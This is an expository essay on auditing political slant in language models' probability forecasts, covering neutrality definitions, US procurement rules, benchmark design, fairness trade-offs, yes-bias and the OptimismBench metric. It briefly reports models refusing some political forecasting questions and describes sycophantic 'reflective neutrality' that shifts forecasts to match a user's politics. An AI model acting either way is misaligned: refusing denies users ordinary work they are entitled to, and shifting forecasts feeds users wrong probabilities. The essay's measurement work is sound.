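Fisher and colleagues do not conclude that developers should give up. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it. They had whole conversations and political opinions in mind, and the eight differ a good deal in how well they suit a probability:

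| Approximation | Applied to a probability | Value for forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model gives no number | Fair only if it refuses both sides' questions equally |
| Avoidance | The model gives a related fact, such as how often governments win re-election | Users may take the fact as the forecast |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model gives several estimates and explains who holds them | Useful for disputed causal claims, but leaves no single number to score |
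| Output transparency | The model labels its estimate with a likely lean | Useful if someone has measured the lean |
| Uniform neutrality | The model gives the same number whoever asks | Essential, and testable without outcomes |
| Reflective neutrality | The model adjusts the number to the user's politics | Harmful |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's measured slant | Useful, because users can correct for it |
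| Neutrality through diversity | Users compare models with different leans | Works only if the leans differ |

Uniform neutrality fits forecasts best. It requires a model M to give about the same answer to a question x under two sets of information about the user, K and L, or M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L). The user's language is one such piece of information. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which models' answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. A forecast about who will control the territory next year should not depend on the language of the question.

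The approximation also covers how a model treats comparable politicians. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a model should express similar sentiment about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, but it can do so while giving them different chances of winning.

Reflective neutrality, which mirrors the user's views, is harmful because it is sycophancy. If a forecast changes with the user's party, at least one group gets the wrong probability. Mirroring a user's opinions, by contrast, can be defended as respect for that user's choices.

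The paper reports that most models at the time had a liberal bias, which makes neutrality through diversity hard to achieve in practice. For example, averaging three models that lean left by 2, 4 and 6 points still leaves a left lean of 4 points.

The paper also warns that one political side may have better information than the other, so treating them equally could mean relying on worse sources. For example, a forecaster who gave equal weight to each party's favourite pollsters would lose accuracy if one group had a much poorer record. Weighting pollsters by their record applies the same rule to both parties, even if the weights end up unequal.

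Fisher and colleagues tested which approximations of neutrality four older models used. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in 20.8% of its answers. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement, so the exact figures are uncertain. The test also doesn't show how GPT-4o responds when a user wants a single number.

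### The US government's definition

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), a US executive order of 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. One of them, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

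"Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

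The order does not clearly cover slanted forecasts. Suppose a model gives a party's tax bill a 60% chance of passing when the evidence supports 45%, because its training data is imbalanced. The ban on intentional encoding does not apply, since nobody introduced the slant on purpose. The truth-seeking principle probably does, but the order sets no limit on how far off an estimate may be. An auditor also can't establish intent from forecasts alone, because deliberate and accidental slants of the same size produce the same numbers.

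The White House Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats both principles, without the reference to DEI, and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. At a minimum, agencies must request:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which describes how the developer built and tested the model
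- resources for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Agencies can also request the results of bias tests. The memo gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics, a method Anthropic uses. The memo sets no pass mark, and Hickok (2026) criticises it for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, then drafted a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The first draft restored the DEI example and let the government test models with its own benchmarks without having to disclose them. The June revision kept the two principles but removed the example again, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

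The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and handles government data, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and most of the language about "unbiased AI principles". The remaining requirements are close to the truth-seeking principle. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the models must acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still run automated tests for bias, and contractors must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias.

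For forecasts this is an improvement, because an auditor can measure accuracy but not intent. However, the OMB memo still requires agencies to address the neutrality principle in their contracts until December 2027, unless OMB changes the date. Neither the order nor the memo specifies what to compare a probability with, so an agency that tested forecasts for slant would have to choose a standard, as any other auditor would.

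### One question, five neutral answers

Whether a model's answer looks slanted can depend on which benchmark is treated as neutral, as an invented case shows. A left-wing government introduces a new child benefit, and an auditor asks a model how likely it is that child poverty will fall by at least a fifth within two years. A "yes" would favour the left. Left-leaning experts put the chance at 80% and right-leaning experts at 30%, while prediction market prices imply 45%. Child poverty fell by that much after 40% of comparable past programmes. The model answers 50%.

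| Standard | Neutral answer | Apparent slant of a model that says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning experts | 80% | 30 points to the right |
| Midpoint between the two groups | 55% | 5 points to the right |
| Market | 45% | 5 points to the left |
| Long-run frequency | 40% | 10 points to the left |
| Right-leaning experts | 30% | 20 points to the left |

"Expert consensus" is missing from the table because there isn't one. An auditor could still produce a figure by polling a panel, but it would mostly reflect who was on the panel. With seven left-leaning experts and three right-leaning ones, the median is 80% and the average 65%. With the numbers reversed, the median is 30% and the average 45%. (Whether both groups could be reasonable in holding such different views is a separate matter.)

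The long-run frequency depends on someone's judgment about which past programmes are comparable, although it looks like the most factual of these standards. It also leaves out whatever is unusual about the current one, such as a much larger payment. The market price can reflect such differences, though few traders may bother with a question that takes two years to resolve.

The outcome of this one question would not settle which standard to trust, but the outcomes of many similar questions could. Suppose the auditor collects 400 independent questions with the same spread of estimates, and 45% of the events happen. Chance typically moves that share by about 2.5 percentage points. The result would be strong evidence against the midpoint and both groups of experts, but would only weakly favour the market over the long-run frequency. With enough resolved questions, the auditor can use calibration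 to judge which of the other standards deserve trust on unresolved ones.

Until then, the auditor can report the slant against several standards. At 50%, the direction of the model's slant depends on the choice of standard, so the auditor has no good grounds for calling the model slanted either way. At 70%, the model would lean left by every standard except the left-leaning experts' estimate.

### When one side is right more often

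Some standards of neutrality are mathematically incompatible, so a forecaster couldn't meet all of them at once even if everyone agreed on the facts.

COMPAS is a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants with high-risk scores reoffended at similar rates in both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a score whose high-risk label is equally reliable for both must have unequal error rates. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

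The same arithmetic applies to political claims. Suppose Party A and Party B each make 300 claims about the coming year, and 60% of A's and 40% of B's come true. A forecaster gives each claim a probability of either 80% or 20% and is perfectly calibrated on both parties.

| | Party A's claims | Party B's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Came true | 180 of 300 | 120 of 300 |
| Forecast of 80% | 200 claims, 160 came true | 100 claims, 80 came true |
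| Forecast of 20% | 100 claims, 20 came true | 200 claims, 40 came true |
| Average signed error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| True claims that the forecaster called unlikely | 20 of 180 (11%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |
| False claims that the forecaster called likely | 40 of 120 (33%) | 20 of 180 (11%) |
| Average forecast for true claims | 73% | 60% |
| Average forecast for false claims | 40% | 27% |

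The forecaster has no slant, but supporters of Party B could truthfully complain that it dismissed a third of their correct claims and only a ninth of their opponents'. It meets one version of the equal accuracy standard because its Brier score is the same for both parties, but it fails another because its error rates differ by a factor of three.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a forecaster can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average forecast in both groups for cases that turn out true, and the same average forecast in both groups for cases that turn out false.

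The proof is short. Let y be the average forecast for true claims and x the average forecast for false ones, and suppose both are the same for the two parties. Calibration means that the average forecast for each party's claims equals the share that come true:

Party A: 0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6

Party B: 0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4

Adding the equations gives x + y = 1, and putting that back into either one gives x = 0 and y = 1. The forecaster would have to give every true claim 100% and every false claim 0%.

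Chouldechova reaches a similar result for yes/no predictions through a formula that links the error rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of claims that come true, and PPV is the share of claims called likely that come true. FPR is the share of false claims that the forecaster calls likely, and FNR is the share of true claims that it calls unlikely. In the example PPV is 80% for both parties, so the formula gives an FPR of 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.89 = 0.33 for Party A and 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.11 for Party B, as in the table. If p differs between the parties and PPV does not, FPR and FNR can't both be the same for the two parties.

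A developer who required both parties' true claims to get the same average probability, and likewise their false claims, would have to introduce slant. Subtracting 6.7 points from every forecast about A's claims and adding 6.7 to every forecast about B's would bring both parties' averages to 67% for true claims and 33% for false ones. The forecasts would then lean toward Party B by 6.7 points. A cruder rule, that both parties' claims should get the same average probability overall, would introduce more slant. If that average were 50%, the forecasts would lean toward B by ten points.

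Kleinberg and colleagues choose not to recommend one condition over another, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. In criminal justice, there is a strong moral case for equal error rates, because each mistaken high-risk score can deprive someone of their freedom. There is no comparable case for equal error rates across parties' predictions about inflation. Calibration within each side is the better standard for detecting slant, because slant is defined as a departure from the evidence. Unequal error rates are a reason to check how often each side's claims come true before examining the model.

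The conflict shrinks as the base rates get closer. If 52% of Party A's claims and 48% of Party B's came true, the same kind of forecaster would give A's true claims an average of 69% and B's 67%, a gap of under three points instead of 13. An auditor can therefore avoid most of the problem by choosing, before the outcomes occur, questions on which both parties seem about equally likely to be right.

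## Building a balanced set of questions

A list that includes only the races one party won, or only questions on which "yes" favours that party, can make a model look slanted when it isn't. An auditor can prevent most of these false signals by choosing questions by fixed rules before anyone sees a forecast or an outcome.

### Drawing from a fixed source

The auditor first names a source of questions and a rule for drawing from it. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, describe FABench, a set of 287 general forecasting questions built partly this way. Many of the questions come from calendars of scheduled releases, such as official statistics and central bank decisions. A template turns each release into a question, and a fixed rule sets the threshold, often at the last published value. One question is whether the first estimate of UK growth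 for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. Because the rule sets the threshold, nobody has to decide whether 0.6% or 0.9% would be a fairer test of the government.

Calendars miss many one-off events. Prediction markets can supply questions about these, but an auditor should sample political questions separately because most markets are not about politics. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* sampled 3,000 Polymarket questions, and only 64 of the 1,502 in its later period were about politics. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that half of an early ForecastBench set of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts.

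Writing questions after the event is riskier. Paleka and colleagues point out that news reports mostly cover things that happened, so questions based on them are often ones nobody would have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Some answers can also be inferred from the fact that the question is already being scored. If an auditor in 2026 scores a model on "Will the prime minister resign before 2030?", the outcome can only be yes, since a no would not be known until 2030. FABench has a related weakness because some of its questions were written with the outcomes visible.

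### Coding valence

The wording of some questions shows which side a "yes" favours. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of Kalshi's 2024 US election markets, used the contract definitions to code the "yes" side of 395 markets as Republican or Democratic. It excluded contracts that favoured neither party, such as those about which state would be closest.

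Policy questions require more judgment. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, started from 10,490 published findings in economics and finance. Without showing them the results, they asked four AI models what effect supporters of government intervention would expect and what effect supporters of free markets would expect. They settled each side's expectation by majority vote, and the two sides differed on 1,056 findings. Two economics professors then reviewed 126 classifications and accepted about 94% and 98% of them. But the professors saw each classification before judging it, which makes agreement more likely than if they had coded the findings themselves. Using AI coders to audit AI slant also has a drawback, because a slanted model may misjudge what each side expects.

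It is better to recruit at least two people from each side, who work separately and see only the question and its resolution rule. For each question, they record which side would welcome a "yes" and which side predicted it. These two answers can differ, as in a question about unemployment after a minimum wage rise, so the auditor should decide in advance which one determines the valence.

Coders from only one political side might agree with each other and still be wrong. In *MBIC* (2021), a dataset of news sentences labelled as biased or impartial, labellers with similar politics agreed more with each other. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents coded social media comments. Their party affiliation made a significant difference to how they classified a comment's subject, but not to how they coded the more factual matter of vaccination.

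A common measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a left-wing and a right-wing coder agree on 85 of 100 questions, and each codes 40 as +1, 40 as −1 and 20 as 0. Random labels in those proportions would match 36% of the time, so κ = (0.85 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = 0.77. In the vaccine study, κ was only 0.43 to 0.51.

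Letting coders look things up may help. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), the correlation between liberal and conservative raters' average judgments of political items rose from 0.69 without research to about 0.8 with it. In a second collection of items, research made almost no difference.

Random coding errors shrink the measured slant. If coders give the wrong sign to a fraction e of the questions, the measured slant is (1 − 2e) times the real one, so at a 10% error rate a real slant of five points is measured as four. The auditor should exclude from the main analysis any questions to which the two sides' coders give opposite signs, and report how many there were.

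### Balancing topics and outcomes

The auditor then selects equal numbers of +1 and −1 questions within each topic, because balance across the whole list is not enough. If "yes" favours Party A on every economic question and Party B on every crime question, a model that merely overestimates economic growth will seem to lean toward A.

The two groups should also have similar base rates. In FABench, 62% of questions resolved yes, compared with 22% of 300 Polymarket questions that Wang and colleagues collected in an earlier run. Suppose an auditor took all the +1 questions from the first set and all the −1 questions from the second. A model that answered 50% to everything would be 12 points too low on the +1 questions and 28 points too high on the −1 questions, so it would seem to lean toward B by 20 points.

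### Fixing the resolution source

Each question needs a named document, a release date and a rule for postponements, because small differences in these terms can change how it resolves. Of the 21 questions that FABench's agents wrote on the same events as Polymarket contracts, only two matched the contract's terms exactly. An auditor who uses a market price as the reference forecast should therefore copy the market's resolution rule.

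Resolutions can also be wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite repeated mistaken or controversial settlements on Polymarket, and earlier work in which an AI search tool resolved questions with an error rate of 1–5%. Someone who hasn't seen the forecasts should settle doubtful cases, and the auditor can report the slant with and without those cases.

### Twenty questions about one election

Related questions provide less evidence than their number suggests. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

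1 + ρ(n − 1)

For a cluster of n questions whose errors have correlation ρ, the design effect is 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Twenty questions about one election with ρ = 0.5 have a design effect of 10.5, so they provide about as much information as two independent questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that perfectly correlated questions count as one.

Balancing valence within the election doesn't solve this. If Party A wins unexpectedly, most events that favour A happen and most that favour B don't, so nearly all the model's errors point toward B, however the questions are worded. Telling whether the model was slanted or the result was a surprise requires questions from more elections.

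FABench allows one primary question per family of events and at most two per conflict theatre. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) keeps a single release date and resolution date for each ForecastBench question in one of its datasets, which avoids repeating the same question with different dates. An auditor who keeps related questions should at least treat each election, war or policy as one cluster when calculating uncertainty.

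### Separating yes-bias from slant

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, but models may not. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five older models about legal texts and found that in English they leaned toward answering "no", usually even when "no" meant agreement. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Whether a model leans toward "yes" or "no" can also depend on how the researcher obtains the probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. When the probability came from the model's first output token, the model favoured "no" for both statements in 196 pairs and "yes" for both in four. When the model wrote out a number, it favoured "yes" for both in 47 pairs and "no" for both in ten. An auditor therefore has to measure yes-bias with the same method that produced the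 forecasts.

A simple model separates the two effects:

p = true rate + a + b × valence

Here p is the average forecast, a is the yes-bias and b is the slant toward Party A. Suppose half the events happen in each group, and the forecasts average 62% when "yes" favours A and 54% when it favours B. Then:

62 = 50 + a + b

54 = 50 + a − b

Adding the equations gives a = 8, and subtracting them gives b = 4. The model overstates whatever the question names by eight points and leans toward A by four.

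Without balanced wording, the average error toward A is b + a × (average valence), which mixes the two:

| Share of questions on which "yes" favours A | Apparent slant toward A |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12 points |
| 80% | 8.8 points |
| 50% | 4 points |
| 20% | −0.8 points |
| 0% | −4 points |

The same model could look strongly slanted toward A or moderately slanted toward B, depending only on the list.

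One way to balance the wording is to reverse a randomly chosen half of the questions, so that "Will A keep its majority?" becomes "Will A lose its majority?" But reversing a question also reverses its true rate. If an event has a 54% chance, its negation has a 46% chance, so forecasts of 62% for the event and 54% for its negation would show a yes-bias of eight points and no slant. The auditor must subtract each group's own true rate from its forecasts, estimating that rate from outcomes or a reference forecast.

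Both groups also need a mix of questions about change and the status quo. If every +1 question is about A keeping something and every −1 question is about A losing something, a preference for the status quo will look like a slant toward A. Treating the model's a and b as constant is an approximation that fails near 0 and 100%, where a forecast has little room to move.

### Asking the questions

The same model can give different forecasts on different runs. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a forecaster built on a small open model twice on 500 questions, taking the median of five attempts as each answer. Even so, the answers from the two runs differed by six points on average. Averaging repeated answers from separate conversations reduces this noise but doesn't add evidence about other events, so ten answers to each of 40 questions still count as 40 observations.

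Testing paraphrases of a prompt shows whether a result depends on its wording. Lee and colleagues ran five versions of their prompt three times each. The average accuracy gap between the two sides varied by only about two points within each group of models, so it did not depend on one particular wording.

Some prompts push models toward 50%. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), two Claude Sonnet models given a narrative prompt gave 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) warns models in its prompt that both overconfidence and "reflexive hedging" lose points. An auditor can include a similar warning, but should also report how often the model answers exactly 50% on each side's questions, because hedging only when A is the favourite would be a form of slant.

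Models also tend to answer with certain round numbers. In *Beyond Calibration*, the 960 written probabilities took only eight distinct values, and 70% of them were 5% or 95%. With such coarse answers, a four-point slant would appear as occasional large jumps, which is another reason to average across many questions.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some of FABench's questions, mostly political ones. Wang and colleagues scored each model only on the questions it answered. That is reasonable for a general benchmark, but a test of political slant could miss slant on the questions a model refused. An auditor should count the refusals for each side and calculate how much they could change the measured slant. If a model refuses 10% of the questions, and its slant on those would have been 20 points greater than on the rest, the reported average is two points too low.

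Web search can change accuracy and bias. It improved the overall accuracy of all eight models in FABench, but on geopolitics it helped little or made forecasts worse. In Lu and Zhang's test, search raised one small model's average forecast from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened. A likely reason is that articles about a possible event make it seem more probable. Auditors should run the questions with search to test what users of a search-enabled product get, and without search to test what the model learned in training. When search is on, they should block prediction-market pages, as FABench does, or the model may copy the market's probabilities.

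### When the model already knows the outcome

Old questions are convenient because their outcomes are known, but those outcomes may also be in the model's training data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses the example of a model given a 2021 statement from the US Federal Reserve. If its training data included later commentary, the model could predict that inflation will rise without inferring it from the statement.

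*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leakage as moving a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest estimate to the outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the original, and the Brier score is (1 − w)² times the original. Moving halfway therefore removes 75% of the Brier score. It would also halve a slant measured from signed errors, so a ten-point slant would look like five. Leakage could even create an apparent slant if it covered side A's victories but not its defeats, because errors against A would shrink while errors in A's favour remained.

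Comparing a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff can't settle whether outcomes leaked into its training data. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's cutoff. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, the pattern auditors usually take as a sign of leakage. Training data legitimately gives a model more information about the period just before its cutoff, which helps it predict events soon afterward. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or comparing the model with another whose training data could not have included the outcomes.

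Models' stated training cutoffs are not fully reliable, so *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* leaves a six-month buffer, while Paleka and colleagues suggest using the model's release date as the limit. They also found that restricting a search engine to old pages doesn't remove hindsight. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only after the pandemic began. A model using that search to estimate the chance of a laboratory accident would therefore start with evidence influenced by later events.

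Earlier studies cited by Zhang and Stadie found that telling a model to ignore what it knows fails to suppress recall, so an auditor can't depend on it. The safest option is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes. If that would take too long, the auditor should list the ways the outcomes could still have leaked to the model, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) advises.

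### Disputes over the questions themselves

A past winner of a forecasting competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, has proposed online that researchers measure models' political bias from their forecasting errors. The proposal treats each error as the product of a question's political charge and the forecaster's bias. A critic replied that the choice of questions would itself be political, because someone who opposes a policy may benefit from a popular but false belief about its harms and would resist any question that could show it to be false.

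The proposal's author replied that biases are correlated across topics, so questions about US domestic politics would still reveal a bias on Ukraine even if every question about the war were removed. The critic answered that factions would then have a reason to fight over whole groups of topics. The critic has the stronger case, because the author gave no data for the correlation and Barmettler's Swiss tests found that models' positions on a policy questionnaire did not predict their referendum votes. A fixed rule for drawing questions limits the fighting but doesn't end it, because someone still has to choose the rule. One partial remedy is to let each side nominate half the topics and to report the results for each half separately.

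The critic also objected that official statistics can be disputed. A question that names a government agency as its source becomes a question about what the government will report. Someone who expects a president to raise inflation may also expect the administration to manipulate the figures. The author replied that forecasters are supposed to account for the fine print, and that the two expectations are unlikely to cancel out exactly. If they nearly do, the question has little political charge and the auditor needs more questions.

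That reply is right about resolution but underestimates the problem for valence. Suppose a model's slant against the president raises its probability that actual inflation will pass 4% by 10 points, but its distrust of the statistics agency lowers its probability that the official figure will pass 4% by 12. The model's estimate for the official figure is two points too low overall, and an auditor who coded high inflation as bad for the president would find a slant in the president's favour. More questions of the same kind would only make this wrong result look more certain. Coders should therefore judge the full question, including its source, and the auditor should add questions about measures the government doesn't control, such as private price indices.

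The last objection was that many disputes are about values, since two people can expect the same consequences from a policy and still disagree about whether it is good. The author accepted this for questions such as whether inequality is bad in itself, but argued that most public arguments concern its effects on matters such as growth and crime. The critic doubted that correcting those beliefs would change anyone's values, because people often choose beliefs about consequences to fit values they already hold. But this is a reason to use forecasts to detect slant in probabilities, because beliefs chosen to fit values are likely to err in a consistent direction. A model with no such errors could still favour one side when it recommends a policy.

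## Tests that work before the outcome is known

An auditor who asks a model today about an election in 2028 can't score the answer for two years, and some disputes may never resolve. Meanwhile, the auditor can ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. These tests only compare a model's answers with each other, so the auditor can run them the day the model comes out. But they can miss errors when the model's wrong answers are consistent with each other.

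### Inverted pairs

An inverted pair is two separate questions to the same model, one about an event and one about its negation. The two answers should sum to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, use such pairs to look for a direction in models' errors. They wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, business plans, health habits and public policy, none of which names a party or an election. In one, a student has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. The model estimates the chance that the student passes and, separately, the chance that the student does not. Sixteen models from eight companies answered each question five to ten times. The score for each scenario is:

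Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Cho and Koshiyama label a model optimistic if its average Skew is positive and pessimistic if negative. Fourteen of the 16 models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, and GPT-5.4 at +10.0. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). On 15 control questions that stated the probability outright, such as a 25% admission rate, every model scored 0. In a comparison across six languages, scores varied nearly five times as much between models as between languages.

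To find out where the scores come from, the researchers compared 11 base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat versions that developers made by training them further.

| Family | Pairs | Change in Skew from base to chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 |

The two models in each pair share an architecture and initial training, so the later training probably caused the change. The change went in one direction in all five Qwen pairs and in the opposite direction in all four Llama pairs. The Gemma model went from −17.5 to +36.0, so its two answers summed to 136% on average after the later training. The Mistral result is weak because the base model gave usable answers only 11% of the time.

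### What the pairs measure

Without the brackets, the formula is:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping the words "success" and "failure" doesn't change this score, so it can't show that a model favours good outcomes.

The paper's abstract gives the example of a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, a Skew of −15, which counts as pessimistic. Whether that label is right depends on which answer is wrong. If 15% is the correct chance of failure, the chance of success should be 85%, so 70% is too pessimistic. If 70% is correct, the chance of failure should be 30%, so 15% is too optimistic. An appendix includes a real pair from GPT-5.4, which gives a student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. Cho and Koshiyama call this answer pessimistic, but it has the same ambiguity.

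What Skew does measure is yes-bias. With a as the yes-bias and b as the slant, as before, and t as the true chance of success:

P(success) = t + a + b

P(failure) = (100 − t) + a − b

Adding the two and subtracting 100 cancels out both the slant and the true chance, leaving Skew = 2a. GPT-5.4's score of +10.0 therefore means a yes-bias of five points. The mix of positive and negative scores fits *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which found that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no".

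The difficulty remains if a model distorts the two wordings by different amounts, because two optimistic models can then have Skews with opposite signs. A model that overstates success by ten points and understates failure by four has a Skew of +6, while one that overstates success by four and understates failure by ten has a Skew of −6.

Cho and Koshiyama partly address this by splitting Skew into the average success estimate minus 50 and the average failure estimate minus 50. By their definitions, classical optimism requires the first to be positive and the second negative, and pessimism requires the reverse. A model "overclaims" if both are positive and "underclaims" if both are negative. They report the split for six models, from a smaller set of runs:

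| Model | Success minus 50 | Failure minus 50 | Skew | Label from Skew | Label from the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +7.3 | +5.8 | +13.1 | optimistic | overclaims |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.2 | +5.5 | +9.7 | optimistic | overclaims |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.2 | +6.4 | +6.1 | optimistic | pessimistic |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +3.8 | +1.2 | +5.0 | optimistic | overclaims |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | −1.9 | +5.6 | +3.8 | optimistic | pessimistic |
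| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −7.7 | pessimistic | underclaims |

None of the six models is classically optimistic, and two with optimistic Skew scores are pessimistic by the split, though Haiku only slightly. The authors concede this point for GPT-5.4-mini, attributing its score to "joint inflation rather than directional optimism". They also describe Skew as a measure of internal consistency. That is accurate, but it doesn't support the main result that 14 of 16 models are optimistic.

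The split is also flawed because it treats 50% as the correct average. If success in these scenarios had a 57% chance on average, GPT-5.4-mini's success estimates would be about right. Comparing models avoids this problem, since they were all given the same scenarios. Half the difference between a model's success and failure averages equals b plus a constant that is the same for every model. By that measure, the six models' leanings toward success differ by about five points at most. Haiku (−3.3) and Sonnet (−2.8) are nearly equal, although Skew gives them opposite labels.

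The same cancellation happens with political questions. Suppose Party A has exactly a 50% chance of keeping its majority:

| Model | A keeps its majority | A loses its majority | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Ten-point slant toward A | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Ten-point yes-bias | 60% | 60% | +20 |
| Both | 70% | 50% | +20 |

A slant that the model holds consistently across both wordings cancels out when the two answers are added. Inverted pairs are still worth asking, because averaging the first answer with 100 minus the second removes the yes-bias. For the last model this gives (70 + 50)/2 = 60%, which the auditor can compare with a reference forecast and later with the outcome.

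The paper's self-debiasing test has a similar flaw. Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, and they concluded that the warning removed only about a third of the model's Skew. But a model that followed the warning perfectly would lower its success estimates and raise its failure estimates by the same amount, leaving Skew unchanged. The figures are also inconsistent, since if 49.5 were the mean across both questions, Skew would be 2 × 49.5 − 100 = −1 instead of +10. The test therefore doesn't show whether a warning can reduce optimism.

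### Other consistency checks

Researchers had already tested models' consistency, mostly without recording the direction of the inconsistencies. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and three other models broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people do. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, reached a similar conclusion using claims whose truth is uncertain.

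Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to forecasting questions. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. For example, if a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins. Some checks predicted accuracy well. Across forecasters, inconsistency in conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check on an event and its negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Passing this check is poor evidence of accuracy, since a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass it every time. They also adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent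 and found no reliable gain in accuracy.

Newer models do better. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records, such as three news sources' reports on whether a textile plant would close, along with each source's past accuracy. In separate conversations, the models estimated the chance of closure, the chance that a particular source was careful, and the chance of closure if that source was careful or careless. The first estimate should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the chance of each:

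P(closure) = P(careful) × P(closure if careful) + P(careless) × P(closure if careless)

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed this by less than two points on average. On simple sums, all seven models had a median error of at most two points. But these questions supplied the evidence, so they are more like the control questions in *OptimismBench* than its open scenarios.

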